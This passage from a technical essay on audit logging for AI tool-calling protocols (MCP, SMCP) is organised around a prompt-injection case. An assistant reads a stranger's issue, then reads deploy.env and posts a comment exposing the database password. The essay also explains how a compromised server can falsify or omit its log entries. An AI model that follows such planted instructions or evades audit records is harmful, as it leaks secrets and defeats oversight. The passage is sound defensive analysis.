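The approval field needs this much detail because a bare "approved" could mean a click, a standing permission or an automatic handler. Ideally it would also include the text the dialog displayed. The hash of the tool's definition is useful only if the company keeps a copy of each version, since nobody can reconstruct the text from the hash.

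On its own, this record describes an ordinary comment on a public issue. The trace identifier connects it to the rest of the attack. The July 2026 revision documents how clients can carry such identifiers in `_meta`, using the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for following a request across several programs. The host would create one identifier when the developer typed "Summarise issue 214" and attach it to every call for that task. An investigator who searched for it would find that the assistant read a stranger's issue, read `deploy.env` and then posted a comment. The host has to record the call that read `deploy.env`, because it never passed through the gateway.

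The trace shows the order of the calls, but the investigator would also need the model's context to establish that the issue caused the comment. The trace also does not identify anyone, because the client supplies it and a hostile client can omit it or copy someone else's.

Detailed records can expose secrets. This one contains the database password, so anyone who can read the log can see it. SMCP lets tools require a summary of the arguments instead, which is safer to store but might leave out the text that matters. The company could keep full arguments for calls that publish or send data, encrypt them, and let only a few people read them.

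### Forwarded tokens and shared accounts

The issue tracker keeps its own log, which is a useful check on the gateway's. How much the tracker's log reveals depends on the credentials the issue-tracker server uses.

| What the server sends to the tracker | What the tracker's log can show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A separate tracker token for each user | The developer and the issue-tracker server | The host and the model's earlier calls |
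| The client's own token, forwarded | The identity attached to that token | The server that forwarded it |
| One service account for all users | The issue-tracker server | The user |

The protocol forbids a server from forwarding the token it receives from a client. It permits a shared service account, but this hides more about who acted than forwarding would. If 200 employees use the server, the tracker attributes every comment to the same account, and only the server's own records link each comment to a person. The company also cannot withdraw one employee's access at the tracker without affecting the other 199.

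### Records that a server writes about itself

The server chose what to report through MCP's logging feature, which the July 2026 revision deprecated, so the feature was never an audit system. The specification now directs local servers to write logs to standard error, a separate output stream that the host can capture, and suggests OpenTelemetry as the other replacement. Until the old feature is removed, a server must not send log messages for a call unless the client requested them with that call.

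The replacements have the same weakness as the feature they replace. An attacker who controls the issue-tracker server can make it report that it read one issue when it copied the whole project. The attacker can also make the server leave the call out of its log or attribute the call to another user.

A signed audit entry can still be false. In SMCP's example, the tool service signs its own entry, so a compromised service can sign a false one with its genuine key. Hou and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that the audit log guarantees non-repudiation for every action, meaning that nobody can later deny having performed it.

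Similarly, a hash chain can reveal later changes to an entry, but not that the entry was false from the start. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry alters every later hash. If the company regularly stores the latest hash somewhere the server can't reach, it can detect that an attacker has rewritten last week's records.

A better check is to compare records kept by parties the attacker does not control. The gateway records the calls it forwarded, and the tracker records what happened to its data.

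| Gateway's record | Tracker's record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Read issue 214 | Read issue 214 | The server did what the client asked |
| Read issue 214 | Read issue 214, export project | The server did more than the client asked |
| Nothing | Export project | The server acted alone, or a call bypassed the gateway |
| Post a comment | Nothing | The call failed, or the server falsely reported success |

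The comparison is harder if the server has legitimate background work, such as refreshing a stored copy of the issues. The comparison also cannot show what the server does with data after receiving it. If the server reads issue 214 as requested and then sends the text to whoever wrote the server, both records look normal.

### Detection and prevention

By the time an investigator reads these records, the password is already public, whereas a gateway that refused the call would have prevented the leak. The company can still use the records to limit the damage by deleting the comment, changing the password and withdrawing the standing permission. They would help less with a leaked salary or sales figure, because the company can't make the leaked copy useless by changing the figure.

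SMCP's table of risks does not distinguish between these two kinds of protection. It lists only the audit log as a control for privileges that outlast the reason for granting them. The log can show that a former contractor still has access, but the contractor keeps it until somebody reads the entry and revokes the access.

Records can help with prevention if software acts on them quickly. Suppose someone uses a stolen token to export one project after another. A gateway that normally handles one export a week could suspend the token after the third export in a minute, which would protect the remaining projects but not the first three. It could also suspend the token of an employee who is moving projects to a new system, so the company has to decide which calls justify the interruption. Such a limit would not have stopped the leak through issue 214, which took a single comment.
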